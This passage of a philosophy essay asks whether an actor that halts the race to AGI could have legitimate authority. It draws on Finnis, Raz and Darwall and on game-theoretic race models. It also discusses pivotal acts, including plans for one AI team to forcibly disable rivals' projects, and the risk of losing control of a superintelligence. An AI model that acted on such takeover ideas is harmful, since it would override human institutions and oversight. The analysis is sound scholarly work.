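Raz answered Finnis in the same issue of the journal. He agreed that lawmakers don't allow people to pick and choose among laws, but thought this showed only what lawmakers demand. Their demand settles the matter only if people already have an obligation to obey the law, which is what Finnis was trying to prove. Raz wondered whether Finnis meant that the legal system would collapse if people picked and chose, but found no argument for this in the article. He thought many breaches pose no such threat, because nobody learns of them or they affect only one private person.

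Finnis gives a better defence in *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, and Searl (2014) sets it out in *A Normative Theory of International Law Based on New Natural Law Theory*. A person is supposed to reason that the common good requires people to be law-abiding, that the only way to be law-abiding is to do what the law stipulates, and that he must therefore do it. The seamless web explains only the second step, why someone can't be law-abiding while choosing which laws to follow. For the first step, Finnis argues that law can keep order among so many people only if they drastically limit the occasions when they trade off their legal obligations against their convenience or their own ideas of the social good.

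That argument isn't circular. But people could drastically restrict such occasions and still leave a few, and Raz's undetected, harmless breaches are obvious candidates for those. The farmer's waste probably isn't harmless, but if he says that one more farm makes no difference to the river, Finnis has to fall back on fairness.

Raz, who doubts that fairness creates duties of this kind, also considers how people come to receive the benefits. If someone has no choice about accepting a benefit, or never asked for it and had no understanding that it came with conditions, he doesn't obviously owe anything in return. The farmer can hardly turn down police protection, but he can choose whether to take a buyer to court, and he may have applied for some of his subsidies. Those choices are better grounds for saying that he owes something to the people who made the system work, but we would need a further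 argument to show that he owes them obedience on a matter as remote from his subsidies as river pollution.

Raz also reads Finnis as arguing that farmers may wrongly deny their duty to keep the river clean, and that an obligation to obey the law would correct their mistake. Raz replies that lawmakers make mistakes too. If people obey all laws, they may lose whatever they gain on the river through bad laws on the treatment of old-age pensioners or the mentally ill. This is a good objection to the view that we should obey lawmakers because they know better. But Finnis's farmer may well be right about the river, and Finnis thinks he should comply anyway.

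In his most interesting reply, Raz asks what happens ten years later. If people have long since forgotten the scheme, the farmer achieves nothing by complying, except perhaps to avoid a penalty or a misunderstanding. If people generally follow it, he has a reason to comply. The law is the same in both cases and only people's behaviour differs, so Raz concludes that the reason to comply is the practice, not the law. Regan reports that Raz conceded in 1989 that people may ignore a coordinating scheme that doesn't catch on, which applies the same thought to a scheme that fails from the start.

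### Whether the reason is the law or the practice

Raz's comparison keeps the law the same and changes the practice. Suppose instead that the law changes and the practice stays the same. The river has been clean for ten years when parliament accidentally repeals the law, and everyone goes on behaving as before. An angler who values the clean water has as much reason to do her part as she did the day before, as Raz would expect. But the farmer never thought the clean water was worth the burden. He complied because his fellow citizens had settled the question by a fair procedure, and after the repeal he no longer has that reason. The practice seems to explain why supporters of the scheme should keep to it, but if opponents have a duty to keep to it, the law has to be part of the explanation.

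Raz could respond that the farmer may be wrong about what he has reason to do, in which case the practice is enough to give him a reason to comply. How far this answers Finnis depends on whether there is a best way to run the river. Finnis thinks a community often has to choose between incompatible options that are all acceptable, and that the choice brings benefits only if nearly everyone sticks to it, whether or not they still agree that it was better than the alternatives. If pure water and limited dumping are both reasonable, a farmer who preferred limited dumping hasn't made a mistake that he could correct by learning the facts.

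Finnis's case looks much weaker when the law is still in force but people no longer follow it. If the farmer's neighbours have all gone back to dumping, it's hard to see how joining them would be unfair to them. The most plausible view may be that a dissenter has a duty to comply only if the decision was fair and others generally comply with it.

Finnis returned to the dispute in 1989, arguing that Raz and other critics had missed the point of talking about coordination. He thought its main use was to show that law gets its moral authority from letting individuals coordinate their actions for the common good without forcing them into a single national enterprise. Farmers and anglers can have quite different aims and still live under the same laws. As Searl explains Finnis's position, the authority of a particular law is part of the broader authority of the legal order, which is the salient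 means of settling the community's problems. On this view, a forgotten rule about the river is a weak objection to the theory, because what matters most is the general practice of settling disputes by law. But that doesn't explain why anyone has to follow the forgotten rule.

Duke (2013) thinks that Finnis could have made a stronger case. Finnis emphasises that the common good is instrumental, meaning that it matters because it helps individuals to live well. Duke argues that this leaves him open to Raz's objections that some laws make no moral difference and that people often don't need a government to coordinate them. If a legal order is valuable as a means, a law that achieves nothing gives nobody a reason to obey it. Duke finds a different idea in some passages of Finnis, that the common good is an integral part of each individual's good. On this view, the farmer would live a better life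 by dealing fairly with his neighbours, whatever happened to the fish. Duke thinks that Raz hasn't adequately answered this version, though he says that this account of the common good is more contentious.

It would be especially contentious for an AI company, since a company doesn't have a life that can go better or worse in the way the farmer's does. Its employees do, and they might see being good citizens as part of living well. Raz similarly thinks that people who identify with their community can acquire a duty to obey its laws, much as friends acquire duties of loyalty to each other. Such identification is valuable if the community deserves it, but nobody has a duty to identify with their community. An engineer might well identify with her country, but she is less likely to identify with a rival company that has just shut down her laboratory.

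### A halt with no legal system behind it

Suppose a company or a foreign state announces a halt. It has never made rules for the other racers before and doesn't intend to make any more. One of the developers thinks the halt is a mistake. Could that developer reason as the farmer did? The race-ending actor doesn't protect the developer's property, enforce its contracts or give it a vote. The actor's supporters haven't lost on an earlier question and accepted the result, and they won't have to on a later one. The only benefit the actor can point to is that it has saved everyone from a disaster.

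But the developer doesn't believe there was going to be a disaster, or thinks the protection isn't worth the harm the halt does. The farmer's case works because nobody disputes the benefits that put him in his neighbours' debt. He may think clean rivers are a waste of money, but he is glad his barn is still standing. A halt that settles a single question gives a dissenter no such undisputed benefits. The developer may be wrong about the danger and have benefited without knowing it, but the actor can base its authority on that benefit only after winning the argument about the danger. Finnis's theory is attractive largely because the farmer's duty doesn't depend on winning the argument about the river.

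The actor could try to supply what is missing by compensating those who stopped, sharing the profits from safe AI systems, letting the racers vote on later changes and submitting to the same inspections as everyone else. A dissenting developer would then receive things it valued from an arrangement that other racers also contributed to. The actor would also have to follow its own rules. If it kept training new models after ordering everyone else to stop, it would be like the factory owners who exempted themselves from their own ban on dumping.

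Finnis's argument from fairness gives little support to an actor that only halts the race. The argument would be stronger if the actor ran a broader system, but the actor would then be something like a government and would need a much broader justification than having ended a race. Raz's independence condition would also become harder to satisfy as the actor decided more of the racers' affairs.

### Domestic and international law

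A company subject to a halt passed by its own legislature is in much the same position as the farmer. Courts enforce its contracts with chip suppliers, the police can pursue anyone who steals its models, and its competitors obey laws that protect it. If the legislature passes the halt by the usual procedure and applies it to every developer, then by Finnis's argument the company has a presumptive duty to comply, even if it thinks the policy is foolish. But the authority belongs to the legislature, so a leading AI company that lobbied for the law would have no more right to give its competitors orders than the environmentalists have to give them to the farmer.

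Suppose the river rises in another country, where factories go on dumping. The farmers downstream pay to comply with their own country's law and still don't get clean water. A country that halts AI development alone could find itself in the same position. On Finnis's argument, its developers would still have some reason to obey, because their fellow citizens obey laws they disagree with too. On Raz's view, it would matter much more whether the national halt achieved anything, for example by making other countries more willing to stop.

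Searl applies Finnis's theory to international law, which he describes as a salient way for states to settle their coordination problems. His example is the territorial sea, the strip of water that a coastal state controls. Many states used to claim three nautical miles, a distance originally based on the range of a cannon shot from shore. In 1960 a United Nations report counted 22 states that claimed three miles, 29 that claimed between four and twelve, and one that claimed 200. Britain and Iceland had already quarrelled over fishing rights as Iceland extended its claim. Years of conferences produced no common limit until the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention set a maximum of twelve miles. By 2011, 143 of the 150 states with a territorial sea kept within that limit.

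This is impressive, since the states began with different preferences and strong interests. But coordinating an AI halt would be harder. Each coastal state gained a strip of sea from the agreement, and it's difficult to claim one in secret. About 95% of the states complied, and the rule is useful despite the seven that didn't, but a halt might well be useless if seven states went on racing to build AGI. The negotiations also took more than twenty years, counting from the first United Nations conference in 1958.

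Searl argues that states have a general moral duty to obey international law, mainly because it can't serve people's welfare unless states comply, and partly because of fairness. The duty is presumptive and depends on the justice of each rule. He acknowledges that international law is not an integral system and relies heavily on the cooperation of the states it governs, but he thinks this makes compliance morally more important. The lack of an integral system also weakens the comparison with the farmer, because states can decline to join many treaties and often see others decline. A state that objected to a halt might still owe other states something, since it would have benefited from their respect for its coastal waters and trading rights, but it has lived under a much looser legal system than the farmer has.

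How the actor establishes the halt also matters. Searl notes that states usually give international bodies their authority by treaty, whereas rulers within countries have often simply taken power. Finnis thinks the sheer ability to settle a community's problems can give someone authority, but a halt that one state imposed on the rest would still lack the treaty basis Searl describes. If the states negotiated the halt themselves, Raz's objection about unrequested benefits would have much less force, because each would have asked for the others' restraint and agreed to the conditions.

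Their consent would have to be voluntary, though. Raz accepts that people can bind themselves by agreeing to obey a reasonably just government, but he says the only time he did so was during his military service, when he would have been court-martialled for refusing to take the oath. He doesn't think the oath ever bound him. A state that signed a halt because the race-ending actor was threatening to destroy its data centres could say the same about its signature.

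## Directing traffic and occupying a country: authority from being able to act

Few governments began with the free agreement of the people they govern. If authority required such agreement, hardly any state would have authority, and a race-ending actor without a treaty would be in much the same position as most states. Finnis doesn't think authority requires it. He thinks the people who should exercise authority over a community are those who can in fact settle its coordination problems. He treats this ability as presumptively decisive, meaning it gives them authority unless something serious enough counts against them. This looks like the most promising part of his theory for a race-ending actor, because the ability to end the race seems to be the one qualification it certainly has.

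### Rulers whom nobody appointed

Finnis thinks political theorists have gone wrong by asking who gave a government its authority, the way a lawyer asks who sold a house to its owner and whether the seller owned it. If every authority needed an earlier one to appoint it, the chain would have to end in something like an original contract, in which the people handed over an authority they already had. Cardinal Bellarmine argued in the early seventeenth century that reason requires a government but doesn't pick out any particular person or class to govern, so authority must belong to the whole community, which passes it on to kings or assemblies. Finnis accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, because people need an authority when they can't agree unanimously on what to do, and saying that they all hold it together doesn't help them decide.

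Finnis instead requires that people will in fact probably, by and large, act on what a particular person or body says, and not on what a rival says, even when they would have preferred a different decision. They may do so out of fear, hope of profit, respect for age or a belief that God chose the ruler. Finnis thinks some of these motives are more reasonable than others, but he doesn't make the ruler's authority depend on them. He cites the fifteenth-century judge Sir John Fortescue, who believed that nearly every realm began with a usurpation and that wicked founders could still establish a government with real authority. By the same reasoning, successful revolutionaries can have authority even though the constitution they overthrew gave them no right to govern.

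This view differs from the doctrine that might makes right, though the two sound alike. As Finnis argues in *Philosophy of Law*, a bare fact can't rationally be a reason for anything unless people will promote some good by acting on it. For example, a rope on a quayside gives nobody a reason to act until someone falls in the water. Similarly, a ruler's ability to get people to act together matters only because people need things they can't achieve without direction.

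Effectiveness also isn't enough for authority if the ruler uses it badly. Finnis requires rulers to act for the common good, and he thinks nobody, rulers included, may deliberately destroy a basic good such as life for the sake of a better result. He also thinks that if a community has constitutional rules about who governs, its members should normally follow the person those rules designate and refuse to follow anyone else. His rule of thumb is that a ruler's decision has authority if reasonable subjects who cared about the common good would think they ought to consent to it. By that standard, a decision could lack authority even if everyone went along with it.

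An AI company that tried to command its rivals would have trouble meeting the constitutional condition, because those rivals are already subject to governments with laws about who may give them orders. A coalition of governments would have less trouble, since no world constitution specifies who may regulate AI.

Raz gives effectiveness a smaller role than Finnis, who treats it as enough for authority unless there is a reason to think otherwise. As Star and Delmas (2011) explain in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Raz thinks a political authority can hardly ever be legitimate without actual power, because the case for having one rests largely on its ability to solve coordination problems and get people out of prisoner's dilemmas. On either view, a powerless institute with a perfect plan for a halt would have no political authority.

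Finnis's version has an odd result when there are only a few subjects. In a country of fifty million people, one person who refuses to recognise a new government doesn't make it less effective, so he can't escape its authority by refusing. But suppose there are only three leading AI developers and one of them ignores the halt. The other two may well abandon it too, and then nobody is following the actor's directive. If the actor's authority depends on its effectiveness, the developer that refused has ensured that it had no duty to comply. A small developer's refusal wouldn't have this effect, so the argument would bind the developers who matter least to the race but let the most powerful ones decide whether they were bound.

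### The crash and the occupying army

Leslie Green discussed two examples in 2007 that help to test the idea. In one, a driver gets out of her car after a crash and starts directing traffic. Nobody appointed her, but once other drivers are following her signals, anyone who ignores them may hit an oncoming car. In the other, an army has occupied a country and must keep order there. The inhabitants didn't choose the army and may well hate it, but it may be the only body that can stop the looting and get the water running again.

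The driver is among the best examples of authority from effectiveness, but her authority would be very small. It would cover only who goes next, and it would end when a police officer arrived, since the law designates the officer. She may have no authority at all, because her signals, like the announcement to the ten laboratories, could give people a reason to wait without giving her a right to be obeyed. If she keeps her hand up while she answers her phone, and a motorist can see that the road is empty for a mile, it's hard to see how he wrongs her by driving on carefully.

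Both examples are better evidence of a duty to act than of a right to be obeyed. The driver perhaps ought to help if nobody else will, and the army certainly ought to. The Hague Regulations of 1907 require an occupying army to restore public order as far as it can, but they forbid it from making the inhabitants swear allegiance. People often have a duty to act without any right to be obeyed. For example, a doctor who meets an injured walker on a mountain ought to offer to treat her, but she is free to refuse.

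Perhaps someone with a duty to act at least has a right that others not get in the way. Finnis considers a concept of governmental authority limited to this right, under which rulers are entitled not to be impeded or replaced but nobody has to obey them. He thinks it so inferior to the ordinary concept as to be irrelevant. The race-ending actor might be able to show that someone had to act and that the racers shouldn't have obstructed it, but on Finnis's account that wouldn't give it authority.

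Green raises three difficulties for the view that being able to do a task gives someone the authority to do it. Capacity is hard to judge in advance, several candidates may be able to act, and calling something a "task" assumes that it must be done. All three are more serious for halting the race to AGI than for clearing a traffic jam.

The driver can find out in a few seconds whether people will follow her, and if they don't, she can get back into her car. An actor that announced a halt and overestimated its influence might leave the cautious developers stopped and the reckless ones still racing. Even overwhelming power wouldn't remove the uncertainty. The United States alone had atomic bombs in 1946, and it still had to ask other states to accept its plan for controlling them. Finnis requires only that people will probably comply, not that the actor be certain they will. But a developer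 has to decide on the first day whether it has a duty to stop, and without an earlier halt to learn from, its estimate of everyone else's compliance would be little more than a guess.

Suppose two drivers could direct the traffic, one at each end of the blocked stretch of road. If both wave their own queue through, the cars will meet in the middle. Finnis's requirement that people follow one authority and not its rivals settles who has authority once somebody has prevailed, but not who should stand aside beforehand. Similarly, two states might each be able to impose a halt on terms that suited themselves. If authority went to whichever established its halt first, both would have a reason to hurry, possibly by building more powerful AI.

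The argument also assumes that somebody has to do the task. The motorists could wait twenty minutes for the police. An occupied country does need order, but the army may have caused the disorder by invading. An AI company would be in a similar position if it had done as much as anyone to start the race and then announced that it alone could end it. Finnis's argument is strongest when a community plainly needs somebody to settle its affairs and the only question is who. But some of the racers disagree about whether to halt at all, and a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary doesn't believe that anyone needs to bring about a halt.

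Finnis discusses in a footnote how Britain used to claim jurisdiction over its protectorates on the ground that the Crown had power there by treaty, grant, usage, sufferance and other lawful means. He thinks the philosophy behind this formula is sound. But many people in those territories already had rulers and would have disagreed with the British about whether they needed new ones.

### Standing to give orders

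Even if it were clear that the race must end and that only one actor could end it, Darwall would deny that this gave the actor a right to command anyone. His example of the financial expert was an objection to Raz, but it rests on a general theory of authority. If someone is treading on your foot, you can demand that he move, and so can a bystander, as a representative of the moral community. Darwall thinks these demands give the man a special kind of reason to move, because he is answerable to the people who make them. On his view, authority always involves a relationship of this kind, and no amount of benefit can create one by itself.

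Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, therefore says that Raz's normal justification thesis supplies reasons of the wrong kind. In *from the second person*, an interview with Richard Marshall, he distinguishes whether it would be desirable to treat someone as an authority from whether that person has the authority. One of his examples is an alarm clock that plays a recorded order to get out of bed. The owner might get up more reliably by treating the recording as a binding order, but he hasn't disobeyed anybody if he goes back to sleep.

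Raz replied in 2010 that he and Darwall were explaining different things. Darwall is interested in who may demand that people perform their existing duties, or compensate others for failing to. Raz is interested in the power to give people new duties, the kind governments claim over citizens and parents over children. He denies that this power includes the standing to hold people to account.

Star and Delmas side with Raz. They compare a lifestyle coach whom a client has hired with a stranger who has secretly collected the same accurate information about the client and gives him the same life-changing instruction. Most people would say that the coach might have authority and the stranger has none. A follower of Darwall can explain this by the contract. Star and Delmas think Raz can explain it just as well, because the client has good grounds for trusting the coach and none for trusting the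 stranger. They even accept that an alarm clock could have authority if its instructions reliably got people to act on their reasons.

The stranger is an uncomfortable comparison for a race-ending actor, because nobody hired the actor. On Raz's account, the actor could strengthen its claim to authority by publishing its evidence of danger, which would give the racers grounds to trust it. On Darwall's account, trust wouldn't be enough. The disagreement would matter even more if an AI system ended the race. If Star and Delmas are right about alarm clocks, an AI system could in principle have authority. If Darwall is right, people would first have to settle whether they and the system could be answerable to each other.

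On Darwall's theory, though, someone whose life a training run endangers can presumably demand that the developer stop, and so can anyone else on that person's behalf. The actor can therefore make this demand, but so can people who had no part in ending the race. Being entitled to make it doesn't give anyone the power to decide that the halt starts on 1 March, or that it applies to training runs above a certain size. Those would be new duties, and to impose them the actor needs the kind of power that Raz describes. So even if Raz's reply succeeds, the actor's authority would mostly concern the terms of the halt. The actor might also have no right to punish developers who broke those terms, since Raz separates the power to impose a duty from the standing to hold people to it.

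Whether people accept an actor's standing also affects what it can achieve. Darwall told Marshall about prisoner's dilemma experiments in which people were willing to spend resources on holding others to account. Being held to account tended to make the others cooperate only when they regarded it as legitimate. If racers behave similarly, an actor whose standing they reject will be less effective than one would expect from its resources.

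### Bans and bollards

A council can keep lorries out of a village by banning them, or by putting two concrete posts at the end of the street, too close together for a lorry to get through. A driver who turns back because of the ban is obeying the council, but he isn't if he turns back only because his lorry won't fit between the posts.

Raz points out that governments do a great deal by means of the second sort. They have always built roads and dug canals, and they increasingly use their economic power to get results that would once have taken legislation, for example by giving contracts only to equal opportunity employers. None of this requires authority over the people affected. Even the government's own officials could in principle work under ordinary contracts, without accepting that it had any authority over them. Similarly, a state that controlled the supply of advanced chips could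 refuse to sell them to anyone training very large models. Developers would then have to change their plans without having been ordered to.

Force, like the concrete posts, can control what people do without being an exercise of authority. Star and Delmas quote Raz's example of knocking out people who have a dangerous disease and locking them up to protect the public. He supposes that this is justified, but it isn't an exercise of authority over the patients. For Raz, coercion involves authority only if it comes with an appeal to people's duty to comply. "Stop, or we will destroy your data centre" is just a threat. An actor that also told the developer it had a duty to stop would be claiming authority, though the claim could be false.

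One actor might end the race by announcing a halt that the ten laboratories can follow, making each confident that the rest will stop. Another might end it by disabling all their hardware. The laboratories would then have nothing left to decide, so they wouldn't need confidence in one another. All ten would have stopped, but they wouldn't have coordinated, just as ten drivers don't coordinate when their cars break down at the same moment.

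The actor that disables the hardware may save everyone's life, but it doesn't give the racers anything to follow, so the argument for its authority doesn't apply. The argument could apply if the actor disabled only the one laboratory that was certain to refuse, reassuring the other nine that they could safely stop.

### The pivotal act

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky originally defined pivotal acts by their results, not by whether they stopped anyone from doing anything. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes the start of his definition, which refers to actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He warned readers not to stretch the term to cover all useful research. By late 2021, researchers were using it for events that secured a good outcome or made one far more likely. In one early example, which leaves everyone free to race, an AI system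 simulates fifty human researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, so they do a year of AI safety work in about 53 minutes. The simulated researchers might well gain authority from their expertise, but not from giving the racers a way to coordinate.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticised a more aggressive idea, that the first team to build safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated this. He agreed with them that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world allowed other projects to keep running, one of them would probably build an unsafe system. But he didn't think this meant the first team had to stop them itself. Before it had AGI, it would probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had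 doubted the danger. They could then help to regulate the technology.

Critch also thought that merely planning such an act would do harm. Other companies would hear about the plan from people who changed jobs, and would fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety. They would then take more risks to avoid losing. The team would feel pressure to act quickly, before its competitors could shut it down or defend themselves. If he is right, an actor that intends to end the race this way makes it worse in the meantime, and then claims credit for ending it. That would count against the actor under Finnis's requirement to act for the common good.

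Critch's most important point for the question of authority is that it matters who acts. He accepts that humanity should have some way of shutting down AI systems that are getting out of control, but he doesn't think AGI companies should be the ones preparing to do it. This is close to Green's point about several candidates, because a company may be able to do a necessary job without being the right one to do it. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch's sequel, suggests that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through a series of actions. He grants that this takes more coordination than a single act, but thinks it may be more feasible and less risky.

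One reader objected that supporters of pivotal acts aren't committing a fallacy. They expect that the institutions Critch wants to involve won't listen, and in that case "humanity should do X" isn't a plan. This is a serious objection to Critch's strategy. If every government had ignored good evidence of an imminent catastrophe, it would be hard to blame a company for acting alone. But that would only excuse the company's use of force, not give it authority, as in Raz's quarantine example.

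Another reader suggested thinking of the problem as a trade-off between technical and political ability, where someone with unlimited ability of one kind wouldn't need the other. Finnis's effectiveness is political ability, because it consists in people acting on what a ruler says. An actor that can perform a pivotal act may have almost none. For example, a recluse might be able to switch off every data centre in the world but unable to persuade his neighbours to do even a small thing. He could end the race, but he wouldn't be effective in Finnis's sense, so he would have no authority even on the theory most favourable to him.

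### Keeping order afterwards

The recluse might acquire authority later. Suppose the racers could rebuild their data centres within three years, and hospitals and power companies had been relying on the hardware he disabled. Somebody would have to decide who got the remaining computing power and what they could use it for. If people generally followed the recluse's decisions and ignored everyone else's, he would be in a position like that of Fortescue's usurpers. Finnis observes that unauthorised rulers very often begin by laying down rules about who will hold authority in future. A race-ending actor that quickly handed control to a body chosen by the affected countries would have a better claim to authority than one that relied on people's fear of what it might switch off next.

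An occupying army has to govern because the old government can't, but a pivotal act that destroyed only AI hardware would leave every country with its legislature, courts and police. Finnis thinks people should take directions from whoever their constitution designates, so a developer should look to its own government for rules about computing power. The actor could bring the governments down as well to create the need for a new authority, but that would do enormous damage to the common good, which authority is supposed to serve.

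Where existing governments couldn't manage a task, such as dividing scarce computing power between countries, the actor might gain some authority on Raz's account too. That authority would come from the rules it made afterwards and wouldn't extend back to the act itself. For example, a developer that kept one machine hidden when the other machines shut down broke no order, because there was none at the time. If the actor later required everyone to declare hidden machines, and nearly everyone complied, the developer might have a duty to declare its own.

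## Two states racing to superintelligence: what the models say

Opponents of a halt often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the others do. Other people call it a trust dilemma, in which each state would stop if it were confident that the rest would. An actor trying to end the race has a better chance if it is a trust dilemma, because in a prisoner's dilemma states won't keep to a halt just because it is the obvious option to coordinate on. Researchers have built several mathematical models of the race. Most have two racers, and the prize is usually superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything.

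*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by skimping on safety. The risk of disaster can rise if there are more teams, if they are more hostile to one another or, more surprisingly, if they have more information. In this model, no team considers disaster worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Later models drop that assumption, which greatly changes the results.

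### The case for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that states understand this, behave rationally and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should find racing extremely dangerous.

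One danger is war. If an American system could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could try to hide the project, but its size would make that very hard. China might hold back if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Another danger is that the winner loses control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier.

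Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather not build superintelligence as long as it believed that the other wouldn't either. They make a good case that stopping together is better than racing each other, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state must also prefer stopping together to racing alone. Racing alone is less dangerous than racing a close rival, because the racer can take more time over safety. The rival might still attack, and the racer might still lose control or suffer a coup, but whether these dangers outweigh the prize depends on how large they are.

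One of their examples shows how much can depend on what a state expects of its rival. The United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. If it cares only about survival, it will build. But if it came to believe that China was only 5% likely to build, it would stop, even though its own risk of losing control would still be 10%.

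### Where one game turns into the other

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put numbers on the comparison. Two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where it gets nothing.
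- The cost of losing control, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
- The fourth is technological uncertainty. The authors describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always builds it, and the uncertainty works more like luck. The more there is, the less a lead in capability settles who wins.

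A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both states, but there is no such risk if the winner paused.

A simplified example keeps the 15% but leaves out the luck. Suppose the two states are equally capable and the loser of a safe race gets nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it always wins. The table shows a state's expected payoff.

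| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival races, the state does better by racing too, however bad a catastrophe would be, because pausing would give up its chance of winning and leave the 15% risk unchanged. If the rival pauses, the better choice depends on *C*. Racing alone is worth 0.70 when *C* is 1 and 0.25 when *C* is 4, compared with 0.5 for a joint pause. The two options are equal when *C* is about 2.33. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma below that value and a trust dilemma above it.

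To meet that condition, a state only has to think that a catastrophe would be about two and a third times as bad as safely winning the race would be good. If the catastrophe is human extinction, it's hard to see how a state that cares about its own survival could think otherwise.

But the states may keep racing even in a trust dilemma. Let *q* be the probability that the rival pauses. Comparing the two rows of the table shows that pausing is better only if *q* is greater than 0.425 / (0.075 + 0.15*C*).

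| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 94% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 20 | 14% |

Katzke and Futerman argue that states could cooperate even with very imperfect inspections, because joint restraint is so much better for them than a joint race. That seems right if a catastrophe is 20 times as bad as winning is good. If it's only 2.5 times as bad, each state would need to be almost certain that the other would hold back, and a treaty with ordinary inspections might well fail.

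### Four worlds

In the full model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost equivalent to a small lead in capability. Luck makes that boost less decisive. When luck matters a little (an uncertainty of 0.1), a lone racer beats an equally capable rival about 82% of the time, and when it matters more (0.2), about 68%. This weakens the temptation to race, and it lets a state that pauses alone sometimes win and prevent a catastrophe that its rival might have caused.

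The authors sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both states race. In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the state that is ahead pauses and the one behind races.

Equal states can't be in Subversion. For them, the authors' formulas give these ranges of *C*:

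| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race | Trust | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

The argument for the race-ending actor's authority fits the Trust column best. In the last column, each state would pause without being told to and without knowing what its rival had decided. An actor that announced a halt there would get full compliance without having helped anyone, so the compliance wouldn't be evidence of its authority. A greater danger therefore doesn't always strengthen the actor's claim, because nobody needs the actor once the danger is great enough and a state does enough good by pausing on its own.

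Subversion poses another problem for the actor. Suppose the gap is 0.2, with an uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1. The leading state would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and 62% of the time even if it paused while the other raced. If *C* is 2, the leader does better by pausing whatever the other state does, while the other state does better by racing. If the actor told both to halt, the leader would do what it was going to do anyway, and the other state, the only one that needed to change course, would still race.

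### Racers that can watch each other

States in these models choose once and can't respond to what the other does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, but only while either firm's technology is ahead of what safety research can handle. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's.

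The alternative to racing in this model is "pacing." When two pacing firms are level at the limit of what is safe, they advance only as fast as safety research does. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may slow down or wait. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, pacing is an equilibrium too, and at high risk it is the only one.

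To see why, suppose the risk is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. Suppose also that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms switch from pacing to racing, the growth rate of each firm's profits rises by (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1), or 0.5. If the yearly rate of disaster is below 0.5, both firms prefer a joint race, which makes the game a deadlock. A firm that races alone raises its growth rate by (1 − 0.5) × 2, or 1. So if the disaster rate is between 0.5 and 1, each firm prefers joint pacing to a joint race, but prefers racing alone to both. This would be a prisoner's dilemma if the firms had to fix their speeds forever. But because they can watch each other, each can threaten to race if the other does, so pacing can last.

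Firms that can see each other clearly can sometimes sustain a slowdown with no authority over them, which is a problem for the premise that racers can't stop unaided. They may still need help to start it, though. In one illustration at intermediate risk, a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had kept racing. This small loss is enough to stop either firm from slowing down first, even though both would prefer to slow down together.

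In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion about two countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. If they choose only once, they are in a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating alone is greater than the shared harm from the extra risk. If they choose again each round until one of them builds AGI, each can hold back as long as the other does and accelerate permanently if it doesn't. This works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and slower development brings large benefits in the meantime. The threat to accelerate is much weaker when AGI seems close, because there is little time left to carry it out. Countries that had kept to a halt for years on their own might then need outside enforcement.

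The models also suggest that someone could end a race without giving any orders. In the example with the two firms, a disaster rate of 0.4 leads to racing when safety research moves at half speed. If the research moved at 90% of full speed, the firms would gain so little by racing that only pacing would be an equilibrium. A foundation could end the race by paying for the extra research, but it would gain no more authority over the firms than a company that sold them better locks.

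### What a race-ending actor could add

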